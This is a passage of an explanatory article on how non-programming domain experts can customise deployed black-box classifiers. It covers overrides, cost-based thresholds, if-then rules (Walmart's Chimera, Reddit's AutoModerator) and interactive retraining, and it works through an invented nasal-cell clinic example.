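# How non-specialists can customise black-box AI classifiers after deployment

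## What customising a black-box classifier means

A classifier is a computer model that assigns each input to one of a set of categories. Spam filters are classifiers, and so are models that sort online comments into acceptable and abusive, name the animal in a wildlife photograph or tell one type of cell from another. Most are built with machine learning. Developers collect examples already labelled with the right category, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers largely agree with those labels. The people who then use the classifier are usually domain experts, such as cytologists (specialists in cells), content moderators or ecologists, who know the subject but do not program and have never trained a model. They are often the first to notice that a classifier keeps making the same kind of mistake, and sometimes they know exactly why. But they may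 be unable to correct it, because most AI systems reach them finished, with the same behaviour for every customer.

### An invented clinic

Some clinics examine smears of cells from the lining of the nose, because the mix of cell types helps doctors diagnose allergies and inflammation. In an invented example, one such clinic uses a classifier to label the cells in each image. One batch of 1,000 cells contains 100 eosinophils, white blood cells whose number tends to rise in allergic disease. The classifier labels 120 cells as eosinophils, 80 of them correctly. The other 40 are mostly neutrophils, another kind of white blood cell, which this clinic's stain turns red. Red granules ordinarily mark an eosinophil, so the cytologist sees the cause of the errors at a glance.

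Precision is the share of the cases assigned to a category that belong there. Of the 120 cells the classifier labels as eosinophils, 80 are eosinophils, so its precision is 67%. Recall is the share of the cases belonging in a category that the classifier finds. It finds 80 of the 100 eosinophils, so its recall is 80%. Accuracy is less useful here because most of the cells are not eosinophils. The classifier is right about whether a cell is an eosinophil 940 times in 1,000, but one that never answered "eosinophil" would be right 900 times. The total count is also of little use, because false calls and missed cells partly cancel out. The clinic would report 120 eosinophils instead of 100, an excess of only 20, although the classifier made 60 mistakes (40 false calls and 20 missed cells).

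A classifier usually computes a score for every category and chooses the category with the highest score as the label. In a typical neural network, the last step computes an unbounded number z_k for each category k and converts these numbers into positive scores that add up to 1, using the formula p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j), where the sum runs over all categories. For example, a cell might score 0.55 for eosinophil, 0.40 for neutrophil and 0.05 for everything else. Someone who can see these scores can set a threshold, the score above which a case goes into a category. With a threshold of 0.7 for eosinophils, this cell would no longer be counted as one. Although the scores look like probabilities, cells that score 0.7 for eosinophil may not be eosinophils 70% of the time.

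### Two kinds of black box, three levels of access

The cytologist cannot look inside the classifier to find where redness counts towards "eosinophil". Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes two possible reasons for this. A model may be too complicated for any human to comprehend, or its owner may keep it secret. Some models are both. Rudin's example of a secret model that is probably not complicated is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. Outsiders know the input variables and form of a complicated but open model, and can study its parts, but they may be unable even to submit test cases to a secret one. An engineer can print out every weight of an open network that the clinic runs on its own computers, but the printout won't help the cytologist understand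 the network. If the clinic rents the classifier from a vendor, nobody there can see the weights.

Rudin advises people to stop using black boxes for high-stakes decisions and to build readable models instead. This is an objection to customising opaque classifiers at all, and it is strongest when the data are a table of meaningful variables, because simple models tend to do about as well as complex ones on such data. The objection is harder to apply to images. Rudin grants that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, but argues that designers can build some interpretability into vision models without losing accuracy. Opaque classifiers are therefore likely to remain common for cell images, and the clinic already has one.

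Other researchers define a black box by what an outsider can obtain from it, but they disagree about whether a model that reveals its probabilities counts. *Adapting in the Dark* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to a model that returns a probability for each category and hides everything else. *BBox-Adapter* (2024) and *HYDRA* (2024), both about language models, would call that a grey box, and keep "black box" for models that reveal neither their parameters nor their probabilities. *Make me an Expert* (2025), on image segmentation, uses a similarly strict definition, which it calls the true one. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) also treats sampling probabilities as grey-box information, and places fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, under white-box access.

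For a user, it is more helpful to ask how much access their software has to the classifier. At the lowest level, labels only, the clinic's software receives only the word "eosinophil". At the level of labels and scores, it also receives the scores 0.55 and 0.40. A retrainable model accepts new training examples, which change its behaviour. At every level, the user can also change the input, for example by using a different stain or, with a language model, rewording the request.

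These levels describe the tool rather than the model. According to Zhang and colleagues, most commercial services return scores because customers want to set thresholds, but they often withhold the unbounded numbers behind the scores because those numbers would make the model easier to copy. Even when a service returns scores, the clinic's own software may show the cytologist only labels. A customer may also be able to retrain a model without being able to see inside it. *HYDRA* points out that a customer can upload examples to a company's fine-tuning service and get an adapted model back while knowing little about which parts of it changed and controlling only a few settings, such as the number of passes through the data.

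Engineers can adapt a classifier a good deal using only its scores. Zhang and colleagues use a small local model to learn a slight alteration, which they add to every image before sending it to the hidden classifier, which stays unchanged. On ImageNet-C, a test set of artificially damaged photographs, this raised accuracy from 55.5% to 62.6%, and on a commercial service it raised accuracy by 5.2 percentage points for about 40 cents in fees. A new stain also changes the images, so the method might conceivably help the clinic. But it learns from unlabelled images, by making the combined predictions of the two models more confident, so the cytologist cannot use it to teach the classifier that red does not mean eosinophil here.

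### Correcting, customising and building

Research on how to let people in the cytologist's position change their software is called end-user development (EUD). The spreadsheet is the most familiar example. *Exploring the Role of End Users in Performing EUD* (Gargioni, Barricelli and colleagues, 2024) quotes two definitions. The older one, from 2006, covers methods that let users "acting as non-professional software developers" create, modify or extend a software artifact. The newer one, from 2019, covers digital artifacts in general, adds testing, and explicitly requires no knowledge of traditional software engineering. These changes suit classifiers. A trained network has no line of code that reads "if red, then eosinophil", so changing its behaviour seldom looks like editing a program, and a person who has changed it cannot tell by reading code whether the change worked. The field has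 also moved towards AI, and the *Preface* (2025) to the proceedings of its biennial symposium, IS-EUD, lists the customisation of AI systems among its concerns.

What counts as customisation is less settled. Fischer (2026), in *Mindsets, Cultures, and Technologies*, includes configuring a system, composing workflows, adding domain knowledge and reinterpreting the system's outputs. The last is a broad use of the term, because reinterpreting outputs leaves the classifier unchanged, as when a cytologist mentally discounts every third eosinophil it identifies.

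Customising a deployed classifier changes the answers for later cases, including ones nobody has looked at yet, while the original model still does most of the classifying. It differs from an override, which replaces one answer and leaves later answers as they were. It also differs from building a new classifier, which means choosing the categories, gathering examples and training a model to replace the old one.

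Suppose the clinic's software logs overrides. The cytologist relabels 40 cells, but the next batch contains the same errors, so she has only corrected answers. A month later the vendor retrains the model on the log, and it begins to classify red neutrophils correctly. The retraining has turned her corrections into customisation, though she may not know whether the vendor uses the log this way. The line between customising a classifier and building one can be just as unclear. Suppose an engineer adds a small second model that rechecks every cell labelled "eosinophil". The second model is new, but the original's weights haven't changed. The clinic has still customised its classifier, because later cells are classified differently and the original model still does the sorting. If the second model had taken over all the categories, the clinic would have built a new classifier.

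People seldom customise software even when they can. *Conversational Customization of Productivity Systems* (Sreedhar, Kaul and Chilton, 2026) cites earlier studies in which people customised mostly at first setup, after a breakdown or when their surroundings changed. It attributes this to the need arising in the middle of work, away from the settings. In the paper's own trial, eight people spent three days with an email assistant that they could alter by describing what they wanted. They mostly adapted existing patterns, and they ran into new risks, such as messages being filtered out by mistake. A trial with eight email users can't show how often a cytologist would customise a classifier, but a stain that spoils a third of the eosinophil calls is the kind of breakdown that prompts people to try.

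### What the research covered up to January 2023

The main survey of this area is a systematic review by Esposito, Calvano and colleagues (2023), in *End-User Development for Artificial Intelligence*. Between December 2022 and January 2023, they searched Google Scholar with nine strings, including "No-code AI customization" and "End-user development AI". They found 48 results, kept 43 after removing duplicates and doing a first reading, and narrowed these to nine using criteria for language, relevance and the standing of the journal or conference. They then followed references and citations in both directions to reach 22 publications, so more than half came from this step. None of the nine strings contained "classifier", "black box" or "machine learning", so they could easily have missed work described in those terms.

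The review distinguishes five composition paradigms, or ways a user puts a change together. The counts below come from its summary table, which lists some publications under more than one paradigm.

| Paradigm | What the user does | Publications |
|---|---|---|
| Component-based | Assembles blocks or other objects that stand for concepts | 12 |
| Wizard-based | Follows a guided sequence of simple steps | 5 |
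| Template-based | Adjusts the settings of a ready-made function | 4 |
| Workflow and data diagrams | Connects graphical elements into a processing chain | 3 |
| Rule-based | Writes rules that pair a trigger with an action | 2 |

It also sorts the publications by how much the user may change. In tailoring, the user fine-tunes a model for a task that stays fixed, for example by changing the gestures that a recogniser responds to. In customisation, the user alters the model heavily but keeps its general task and architecture. The example given is Teachable Machine, a web tool that lets people train a ready-made network on their own data and labels. In creation, the user has no such limits. The summary table lists 11 publications under tailoring, 10 under customisation and one under creation, but the text names two creation systems, both of which the table puts elsewhere. The table also lists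 the gesture recogniser, the text's example of tailoring, under customisation. The categories are evidently hard to apply, so the counts are best read as rough.

They also don't separate deployed models from those not yet in use. A user of Teachable Machine ordinarily starts with no classifier in service and so is building one, regardless of the term the review uses. Much of the collection concerns making or configuring a model before anyone relies on it.

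The review's closing date, January 2023, was two months after the release of ChatGPT, so it could include little about users who direct a language model in ordinary words. Gargioni and colleagues searched for that work on 3 February 2024 and found 103 papers that mentioned both end-user development and large language models. They kept nine, in which people produced program code, robot tasks, smart-home rules or images, and none was about changing a classifier. *Fostering Inexperienced User Participation in ML-based Systems Design*, by Versino, Turchi and Malizia, reports a wider search over three decades, which selected 38 papers from 2,363 on visual programming tools for machine learning. It concludes that the tools could not be thoroughly customised, required computing skill or had no features to make the models interpretable.

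### The claim of a three-part gap

Two years after the review, much the same team published *Explanation-Driven Interventions for Artificial Intelligence Model Customization* (Esposito, Calvano and colleagues, 2025). The paper divides the existing means of customisation into three approaches and argues, more sharply than the review, that none gives end users what they need to refine an opaque model in use. With rules, users write if-then conditions that influence the outputs. Low-code tools, which replace most programming with menus and visual blocks, let users build and deploy a model but not change its behaviour afterwards. Collaboration interfaces let an expert confirm or override a prediction, but this does not affect future predictions. On this account, the classifier would keep misclassifying red neutrophils however often the cytologist relabelled them.

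Esposito and colleagues have so far supported this thesis by sorting the literature, not by observing users struggle with the three approaches. They use it to introduce their own remedy, an interface for editing explanations in the nasal-cell system Rhino-Cyt, and leave user studies of that interface to future work.

The three parts of the claim are also not equally well supported. The paper's own comparison credits rules with "direct, deterministic changes", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that rules give users no way to change the model. *Editable XAI* (2026) gives a better reason to doubt rules, which is that work on end-user development has mostly used simple if-then rules, and these are hard to connect with complex decision structures. In the clinic, for example, a rule about red neutrophils needs something that detects redness, but the classifier outputs only cell types. The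 part about low-code tools holds for any tool whose work ends at deployment, but a tool that retrained the deployed model on a user's new examples would be a counterexample. The part about collaboration interfaces holds when users only override the model's output, but fails once someone uses the log for training.

*Hybrid Human-AI Socio-Technical Environments in the Digital Age* (Fischer, 2026) applies a broader version of the thesis to language models, describing them as centrally trained, opaque and largely impossible for the communities that use them to modify. Fischer treats fine-tuning, adapters (small trainable additions to a model) and the retrieval of outside documents as limited exceptions that remain under the developer's control. He suggests that this will probably continue because of cost, technical complexity and safety requirements. If that is right, how much the cytologist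 can change depends less on the model's opacity than on the level of access its owner grants. The clinic can test any given method by checking whether, on the next 1,000 cells with the same stain, precision rises above 67% while recall stays at 80% or better.

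## Overrides, thresholds and rules around an unchanged model

The clinic can change a deployed classifier's results most quickly by having its software alter the model's input or output, leaving the weights unchanged. These changes take effect at once, and the clinic can switch them off just as fast. Many work even on a rented model. However, they can use only the information the software has about a cell, which may be no more than its label, its scores and a few facts about the slide.

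### Overrides

The cytologist's override does not change later answers, because the classifier computes each one from an image and its own weights, and the override changes neither. If the same image were submitted again, the classifier would still label it an eosinophil.

The software could store her correction and reuse it whenever the same input returned. Chimera, which Walmart built to sort products into more than 5,000 types, does something similar. Its first stage immediately classifies a product that exactly matches an item in the training data, according to *Chimera* (2016), a summary of the 2014 paper by Sun and colleagues that first described the system. This can work for product titles, which may recur word for word. New photographs of cells practically never match old ones pixel for pixel, so a stored correction would rarely apply.

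Overriding also takes as much work in the hundredth batch as in the first. To remove all 40 false calls, the cytologist has to check the 120 cells labelled as eosinophils. Removing them raises precision to 100% for this batch, but recall stays at 80% because the 20 missed eosinophils are among the other 880 cells. To find those, she would have to look at all 1,000 cells, and the clinic bought the classifier to avoid that work.

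Overrides are routine on Reddit, a discussion site whose communities rely on volunteer moderators. Many communities use AutoModerator, a program that applies rules that moderators write. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) compared disputed moderation decisions with undisputed ones. It found that about one case in seven was disputed and that almost half of the disputed cases involved automated decisions. It also reports that humans frequently reversed automated removals, especially as they gained experience. AutoModerator is not a black box, since moderators can read its rules. But restoring a post has the same limit as relabelling a cell, because the rule that removed the post stays in force.

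*ModSandbox* (2022), which presents a tool for predicting errors in moderation rules, says that when a rule makes mistakes, moderators can either keep approving and removing posts by hand or update the rule. Walmart connected the two approaches by using manual corrections to write rules. Staff in other units sometimes corrected the output of Chimera, its product classifier, at later stages. *Why Big Data Industrial Systems Need Rules* (Suganthan G.C., Sun and colleagues, 2015) explains that rules can capture these corrections and feed them back into the system. The corrections then affect later products, but someone must first work out what the corrected cases have in common.

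### Thresholds and the cost of mistakes

Unlike an override, a threshold applies to every later case, so it matters where the clinic sets it. The right value depends on how serious each kind of mistake is.

Let p be the probability that a cell is an eosinophil, a the cost of a false alarm and m the cost of a miss, and suppose that correct answers cost nothing. Calling the cell an eosinophil is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of the call is (1 − p) × a. Declining to call it one is wrong with probability p, so the expected cost is p × m. The call is the cheaper choice when

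(1 − p) × a < p × m.

Adding p × a to both sides gives a < p × (a + m), and therefore

p > a / (a + m).

The clinic should count a cell as an eosinophil when its probability exceeds the harm of a false alarm divided by the combined harm of a false alarm and a miss. If both mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is three times as harmful, the threshold falls to 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.25, and the clinic should count some cells as eosinophils even though they are probably something else.

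The rule works only if the classifier's scores are calibrated, meaning that each score matches the actual share of eosinophils among cells with that score. Take 100 cells that score 0.25, and count each miss as three false alarms. If 25 are eosinophils, accepting all 100 causes 75 false alarms and prevents 25 misses, which also count as 75, so the two balance, as they should at the threshold. If only 10 are eosinophils, accepting all 100 causes 90 false alarms and prevents 10 misses, which count as only 30. The clinic can test calibration by labelling a sample and comparing the scores with the actual share of eosinophils in each score band. A vendor's own test is of limited use here, because a clinic's stain can turn neutrophils red and raise their scores. The clinic could also do without probabilities by trying several thresholds on the labelled sample and keeping the one with the lowest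 error total, again counting each miss as three false alarms.

A cytologist who keeps seeing cells wrongly labelled as eosinophils will probably want to raise the threshold, whatever threshold the cost rule gives. Suppose she sets it at 0.7, which removes 25 of the 40 false calls but also 10 true ones. Of the 85 remaining calls, 70 are correct, so precision rises from 67% to 82% while recall falls from 80% to 70%. The 10 lost eosinophils are collateral errors, cases that the classifier got right before the change and wrong after it.

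If a false alarm counts as 1 and a miss as 3, the original mistakes have a weighted total of 40 + 3 × 20 = 100. The new threshold raises the total to 15 + 3 × 30 = 105, so the clinic is slightly worse off despite the better precision. With these weights, calling a cell an eosinophil is worthwhile when the chance of being right is above 25%, and 10 of the 35 cells that the new threshold rejects, or 29%, are eosinophils. The scores were also badly calibrated, because if most of those cells scored between 0.5 and 0.7, more than half of them should have been eosinophils.

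The clinic could instead send the 35 doubtful cells to the cytologist. If she removes the 25 false calls and keeps the 10 true ones, precision rises to 84% and recall stays at 80%, with 35 manual checks per 1,000 cells instead of 120. Chimera worked in a similar way at Walmart, which required at least 92% precision at all times but could tolerate low recall. A team of people handled the products that the system did not classify, starting with those that mattered most for sales.

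No threshold can separate a red neutrophil from an eosinophil with the same score. This matters when errors have a common cause, as they may on the livestreaming site Twitch. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), an audit of the site's automatic chat filter, AutoMod, found that nearly 73% of the harmless messages it wrongly flagged from one dataset contained profanity. The audit suggests that AutoMod may rely too heavily on swearing as a sign of hate. The percentage alone doesn't establish this, because the dataset is full of swear words. If it does rely too heavily on swearing, changing the threshold would affect both harmless swearing and real abuse, and a moderator would need some other way to treat them differently.

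### Where rules can attach

An if-then rule can be narrower than a threshold because its condition can refer to anything the software has on record. Suppose one batch of stain, used on only some of the slides, causes most of the clinic's trouble. The software stores each slide's stain batch, so the cytologist writes a rule: if the slide comes from stain batch 12 and the eosinophil score is below 0.8, replace "eosinophil" with the next-highest-scoring category.

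The rule overturns 24 false calls and 6 true ones. Of the 90 calls that remain, 74 are correct, giving 82% precision and 74% recall. The higher threshold reaches the same precision but misses four more eosinophils, because it also rejects low-scoring cells on slides without the stain problem.

| Change | Eosinophil calls | Correct | False | Missed | Precision | Recall | Cost (miss = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
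| None | 120 | 80 | 40 | 20 | 67% | 80% | 100 |
| Threshold of 0.7 | 85 | 70 | 15 | 30 | 82% | 70% | 105 |
| Threshold of 0.7, rejected calls checked by hand | 95 | 80 | 15 | 20 | 84% | 80% | 75 |
| Rule on stain batch and score | 90 | 74 | 16 | 26 | 82% | 74% | 94 |

The rule is worthwhile at these costs, since only 20% of the cells it overturns are eosinophils. It still reduces recall, because it only withdraws eosinophil calls, some of them correct, and cannot find eosinophils that the classifier missed.

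The clinic's rule acts only on the finished answer, whereas in Chimera analysts could attach rules at almost every stage. A rule at the entrance could classify a product immediately and bypass everything else. The remaining products went to several classifiers in parallel, some learned from data and others made entirely of rules. Another component combined the classifiers' votes, and rules could influence how. Finally, a filter applied one more set of rules to the result.

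The filter was necessary because the learned classifiers can outvote rules in a parallel classifier. They kept labelling "necklace pendant" as a necklace, since many necklaces in the training data had "necklace" in their titles. If an analyst had added a rule voting for another label, it might still have been outvoted. A filter rule that no title containing "pendant" may receive the label "necklace" prevented this error regardless of the votes.

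Walmart kept the format simple so that analysts who could not program could write rules quickly. A whitelist rule assigns a type to every product whose title matches a text pattern, and a blacklist rule forbids a type. One whitelist rule labels any product with "ring" or "rings" in its title as a ring, which would presumably include a ring binder unless another rule prevented it. Suganthan G.C. and colleagues call the analysts' work "shallow behavioral modification": analysts spot a pattern of errors and patch it, and developers repair the learning algorithm later, when they have time. A typical team had one or two developers and two or three analysts, so the patches could stay in place for a long time.

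By March 2014, Chimera had 20,459 rules: 15,058 whitelist and 5,401 blacklist. They covered 4,930 product types, while the training data covered only 3,663. About 30% of types had too little training data, and Chimera classified those mainly with rules. The learned classifiers alone had failed to reach 92% precision. After Walmart added rules, precision stayed between 92% and 93% over more than 16 million products. *Chimera* also reports that the system classified over 90% of about 2.5 million products from outside sellers and 93% of 14 million from Walmart's own site.

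The builders reported these figures themselves. They compare the system before and after a period in which Walmart also added training data and paid online workers to check samples, so we can't tell from them how much of the improvement came from rules. The system is also old. *How Walmart uses LLMs to manage its massive product catalogs*, an undated company article by Yang, describes a later approach based on large language models. Chimera does show that people with no programming background can maintain thousands of rules around classifiers they cannot repair themselves, at least with developers nearby.

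### Conflicts, mistakes and old rules

Two rules will eventually conflict on the same case. Suppose the cytologist adds a rule that labels a cell an eosinophil if it scores above 0.4 and the patient has a known allergy. A cell from such a patient, on a slide from stain batch 12, scores 0.55. The new rule labels it an eosinophil, while the old one labels it a neutrophil.

Chimera's rule-based classifier runs all whitelist rules before any blacklist rules, so a blacklist rule can remove a type that another rule has proposed. In the clinic, this would classify the cell as a neutrophil. The order of the rules within each group makes no difference, provided that the rules interact in certain simple ways, which is useful when several people add rules without consulting each other.

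Another solution is to put the rules in order and let the first match decide. *Editable Machine Learning Models* (Vojíř and Kliegr, 2020) presents an editor that does this for models made up entirely of rules, but the same ordering could apply to rules around a black box. The editor ranks rules first by confidence (the share of matching cases for which the rule is right), then by support (which reflects how many cases back it up), and then by length, with shorter rules first. A default rule at the end handles cases that no other rule matches. Users can move a rule up the list by changing its confidence or support, but then those numbers no longer describe the data. They can also test an edited list on a dataset before relying on it.

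People make mistakes in writing rules as well as in combining them. Esposito and colleagues rate rules as requiring moderate expertise, whereas overriding an answer requires none. *Editable Machine Learning Models* describes an experiment by Muggleton and colleagues in which students wrote classification rules by hand from example data. Their rules were on average less accurate than those an algorithm learned. The students already knew the rule-learning method, so a cytologist might well do worse. Editing existing rules may be easier than writing new ones. In another experiment that the paper cites, text classification improved considerably when language-processing engineers refined rules that software had extracted from data, though engineers are not typical users either. Vojíř and Kliegr also note that participants in earlier research almost ignored a rule's support when they saw it together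 with its confidence. A rule that has been right in five cases out of five can then look better than one that has been right in 95 out of 100.

In trigger-action services such as IFTTT and Zapier, users pair a trigger with an action, for instance to save every attachment that arrives from a certain sender. Some triggers are events, which happen at a moment, and others are states, which last, and users can confuse the two. Someone who wants the windows shut whenever it is raining may write "when it starts to rain, close the windows". If a housemate opens a window ten minutes later, the rule won't close it, because the rain has already started. The cytologist would make the same mistake by writing a rule that switches on a stricter threshold when stain batch 12 arrives. Unless she wrote another rule to switch it off, the threshold would still apply to batch 13. A rule that checks each slide's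 stain batch avoids the problem. Sreedhar and colleagues criticise these services more generally for requiring users to anticipate what they will need.

Rules also accumulate. An analyst at Walmart could write 30 to 50 simple rules a day, so Chimera's collection represents about 410 to 680 days of one person's work. Some rules were redundant, as when one analyst wrote a rule for denim jeans and another wrote one for all jeans. When Walmart split the type "pants" into "work pants" and "jeans", every rule for pants became useless. Suganthan G.C. and colleagues found that merging overlapping rules made errors harder to trace, because an analyst then had to work out which part of the merged rule was at fault.

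Bad rules are also hard to find. A labelled test set may contain no examples for a rule that applies to only a few products, such as one that files Christmas trees under holiday decorations. Checking a separate sample for each of tens of thousands of rules would cost too much. One fallback is to sample the output of all the rules together, but this gives their average precision without identifying the bad ones.

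A rule around a black box can also start to do more harm than good because the model has improved. Suppose the vendor retrains the classifier and it stops confusing red neutrophils with eosinophils. If the scores of real eosinophils stay the same, the cytologist's rule will still overturn six correct calls in every 1,000 cells, but there will be hardly any false ones left for it to remove. She has no particular reason to recheck the rule, since neither it nor the stain has changed.

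### Rules that consult the model again

A rule that replaces the classifier's answer discards all the information behind that answer. Daly, Mattetti and colleagues (2022), in *User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations*, propose a layer of rules that avoids this by changing the input and running the model again. Boolean rules join true-or-false conditions, such as "age over 30", with "and" or "or".

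In their example, a bank approves loans for applicants with a master's degree, an income above 50,000 and an age above 30. The bank lowers the age limit to 26, but its model has learned from past decisions and may keep rejecting applicants aged 27 to 30. An algorithm derives short rules that approximate the model's answers, and the layer shows the user the rule that fits the case. The user changes the age limit in the rule from 30 to 26. The layer stores the original rule, the edited rule and an instruction for altering applications that meet the edited rule but not the original. When a 28-year-old applies, the layer changes the age to 31 and resubmits the application. If the model now approves it, age was the obstacle, and the applicant gets the loan. If the model still refuses, perhaps because of other debts, the refusal stands.

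Daly and colleagues call this a soft constraint. With a hard constraint, the user's answer applies regardless of what the model returns, which suits legal requirements. Neither version needs retraining, and the layer can work with labels alone, without scores, as long as it can submit altered inputs.

The researchers tested the layer on four public datasets of 569 to 45,211 cases, repeating each experiment 50 times. No people took part. The corrections came from rules an algorithm had learned from all of the data, apparently including the test cases, so the simulated user knew more than any real one would. Between retrainings, soft constraints did better than the model alone and, on most datasets, better than hard constraints. The exception was tic-tac-toe, where fixed rules define the outcome and hard constraints did better.

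The results were different in an experiment where the model had been trained on only 2% of the data. The experiment compared the soft and hard constraints with active learning, in which software picks the most informative cases for a person to label and then retrains the model. Over 20 rounds of ten cases each, active learning soon overtook the soft constraints, but the hard constraints quickly overtook active learning. A correct rule can evidently carry more information than a label. Daly and colleagues suggest that the owner could use a widening gap between the soft and hard versions as a signal to retrain.

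The layer was tested only on choices between two categories, and on the assumption that rules never conflict. More importantly for the clinic, it needs inputs with meaningful parts, such as the age field on an application form, which it can change from 28 to 31. A cell image has only pixels. Software could reduce the red in the whole image, but this would also fade the granules that the cytologist uses to recognise a real eosinophil.

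### AutoModerator and its successor

Reddit's AutoModerator is probably the best-documented case of people with little or no programming experience using rules to control automated classification. For *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation* (2019), Jhaver, Birman and colleagues worked as Reddit moderators for over a year and interviewed 16 others. They found that moderators depended heavily on the program and needed better tools for auditing and tuning it. MIT Technology Review's *Reddit's automoderator is the future of the internet, and deeply imperfect* (2019) reports that the program saves time and may protect moderators' mental health, but that people still have to correct its mistakes.

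How well they can do so depends on what the rule does with the posts it catches. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025) describes Reddit's review queue as the only place where moderators can systematically check the content that AutoModerator has filtered. If a rule deleted posts without review, moderators would not see its mistakes. In the clinic, the equivalent precaution is to list the 30 cells whose classifications the stain rule overturns, so that the cytologist can look for the six eosinophils among them.

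Reddit has begun to replace this part of AutoModerator. In August 2026 it announced Rules Hub, which uses large language models to assess whether a post breaks the intent of a community's rule. The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026) reports that moderators in more than 700 communities had tested it and that every new community would get it. Rules Hub and two other newer tools will eventually take over AutoModerator's enforcement work, but AutoModerator will keep its other functions. According to Social Media Today, moderators choose which rules to automate and whether a match sends a post to the queue, filters it or removes it. They can preview the effect beforehand and read logs afterwards, which partly provides the auditing tools that Jhaver and colleagues wanted.

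The old rules are not obsolete yet. According to Android Authority (2026), Reddit, which has over 100,000 communities, considers Rules Hub unready to replace existing systems in the larger or more complicated ones. Alipour and colleagues found that even the best language models they tested struggled with disputed cases, and they doubt that better models would help much, because these cases are inherently harder. The models agreed with moderators more consistently on removals than on approvals. Reddit is also restricting outside access to its data and moving third-party tools onto its own platform, so moderators who built their own automation will depend more on what the company allows.

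### A rule with nothing to read

The cytologist's stain rule is a workaround. She would rather write "if the cell is red but has no distinct granules, it is not an eosinophil". Any colleague could apply that rule at the microscope, but the clinic's software cannot, because an if-then rule needs a named value to test. For each cell, the software holds an image, a label, a set of scores and some facts about the slide, such as the date and the stain batch. Granules show up in the image's pixels, but no field records whether the cell has them.

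The same obstacle applies to text. Email filters can test the sender, subject line and keywords, but Sreedhar and colleagues point out that they cannot act on what a message means. Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman (2023) interviewed 15 moderators of Reddit communities that restrict AI-generated posts. The rule was clear, but the moderators had no robust tool for detecting such posts. AutoModerator was not enough because it matches words and patterns, and no particular word or pattern identifies a post as written by AI.

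Sometimes the value a rule needs exists, but the rule language is too simple to use it. Chimera's analysts could not write a rule that a product with "Apple" in its title and a price below $100 is not a phone, even though a price is an ordinary number. A developer could fix that by extending the language. A rule about the granules can't work until somebody produces the missing value. The cytologist could record it by hand, but checking each cell for granules takes about as long as classifying it.

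The alternative is a second model that detects granules and passes the result to the rule, much as Rules Hub uses a language model to decide whether a post matches a rule's intent. Suppose the detector were right nine times in ten, that all 80 correctly labelled eosinophils had visible granules and that none of the 40 falsely labelled cells did. The rule would then overturn 36 false calls and 8 true ones, leaving precision at 95% and recall at 72%. It would remove far more false calls than the stain rule and would keep working when the clinic opened a new bottle of stain. But someone would have to train the detector on cells that an expert had labelled for granules.

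## Retraining with new examples in low-code tools

Training a granule detector would require cells that an expert had labelled. If the cytologist has to label cells anyway, she could use them to retrain the classifier itself. She would only need to supply images with the right answers, without writing a condition or explaining how she recognises the red neutrophils. Low-code tools let users run the training by clicking a few buttons, and some newer ones have a language model run it. However, the user can't directly control which later answers change.

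### Training, looking and correcting

Machine learning specialists traditionally collect a large labelled dataset, choose the measurements a model will use and wait hours or days for training to finish. In *Interactive Machine Learning* (2003), Fails and Olsen proposed a much faster cycle, in which a user trains a classifier, checks its output, corrects some of it and retrains it. Their tool, Crayons, was meant for interface designers who wanted a camera to follow a hand or a laser spot but knew nothing about image processing. The designer painted a few pixels of a photograph as "skin" and a few as "background". Crayons then classified the remaining pixels and laid the result over the photograph, so the designer could paint over the mistakes.

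The cycle works only if training takes a few seconds. Fails and Olsen's *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction* describes how Crayons computed about 175 colour measurements for each pixel and built a decision tree, a branching series of tests on those measurements. To speed up training, Crayons considered only cut-offs in the middle fifth of each measurement's values, so the trees learned less well but users could correct them sooner.

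Five people with brief training tried four tasks, working on each until 98% of the pixels matched a version labelled by hand. The average time ranged from 39 seconds for a laser spot to 5 minutes 20 seconds for skin. People who painted a little before each retraining tended to finish sooner than those who painted a lot. But the 98% seems to refer to the same images that people were painting on, so it doesn't measure how well the classifiers would have done on new ones. This didn't much concern Fails and Olsen, because a designer who saw a failure could add the image and correct it. In a clinic, though, nobody looks at most of the cells after the classifier has labelled them, so failures could go unnoticed.

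Their own example shows how correcting one error can introduce another. The first classifier missed much of a hand, so the designer painted over more skin. The second classifier found most of the hand but also began to label parts of the background as skin. The designer noticed this because the whole image was on the screen, and fixed it with another round of painting.

Sarkar, Jamnik and colleagues (2015), in *Interactive visual machine learning in spreadsheets*, brought the same cycle to a more familiar tool. In their system, BrainCel, users mark spreadsheet rows they believe to be correct, and the software fills in missing values using the most similar marked rows. It colours a row red when even its closest matches are very different from it, which suggests that the user should mark more rows like it. All seven participants, who came from humanities departments and had never studied statistics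 or machine learning, filled in the missing values correctly in under 45 minutes. The datasets were small textbook ones, though, and participants were still confused at times. One deleted the wrong classifications and tried again, but they were still wrong. Others were unsure whether to correct a value by hand, which in the clinic would be an override, or to correct it and then add it to the training rows, which would be retraining.

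### A small layer on a frozen network

Crayons could recognise skin by its colour but could not distinguish shapes, so it would have been little help in identifying a lobed nucleus. Current tools usually start from an embedding, the list of numbers a trained network uses to represent an input. The network has already learned from a large collection to give similar images similar embeddings. The tool freezes the network, leaving its weights unchanged, and trains only a small layer that turns each embedding into a category. This layer can learn from a few dozen or a few hundred examples, and the tool needs to compute each embedding only once, however often the user retrains.

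A nearest-centroid classifier is about the simplest such layer. It averages the embeddings of each category's examples to find the category's centre, then assigns a new case to the category with the nearest centre. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, few of which have an obvious meaning. Suppose the clinic's embeddings have just two numbers, and the first happens to rise with redness. The centre for eosinophils is (3, 1), and the centre for neutrophils is (1, 1). A neutrophil that the clinic's stain has turned red lies at (2.2, 0.5).

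Its squared distance from the eosinophil centre is (2.2 − 3)² + (0.5 − 1)² = 0.89. Its squared distance from the neutrophil centre is (2.2 − 1)² + (0.5 − 1)² = 1.69. The classifier therefore labels it an eosinophil.

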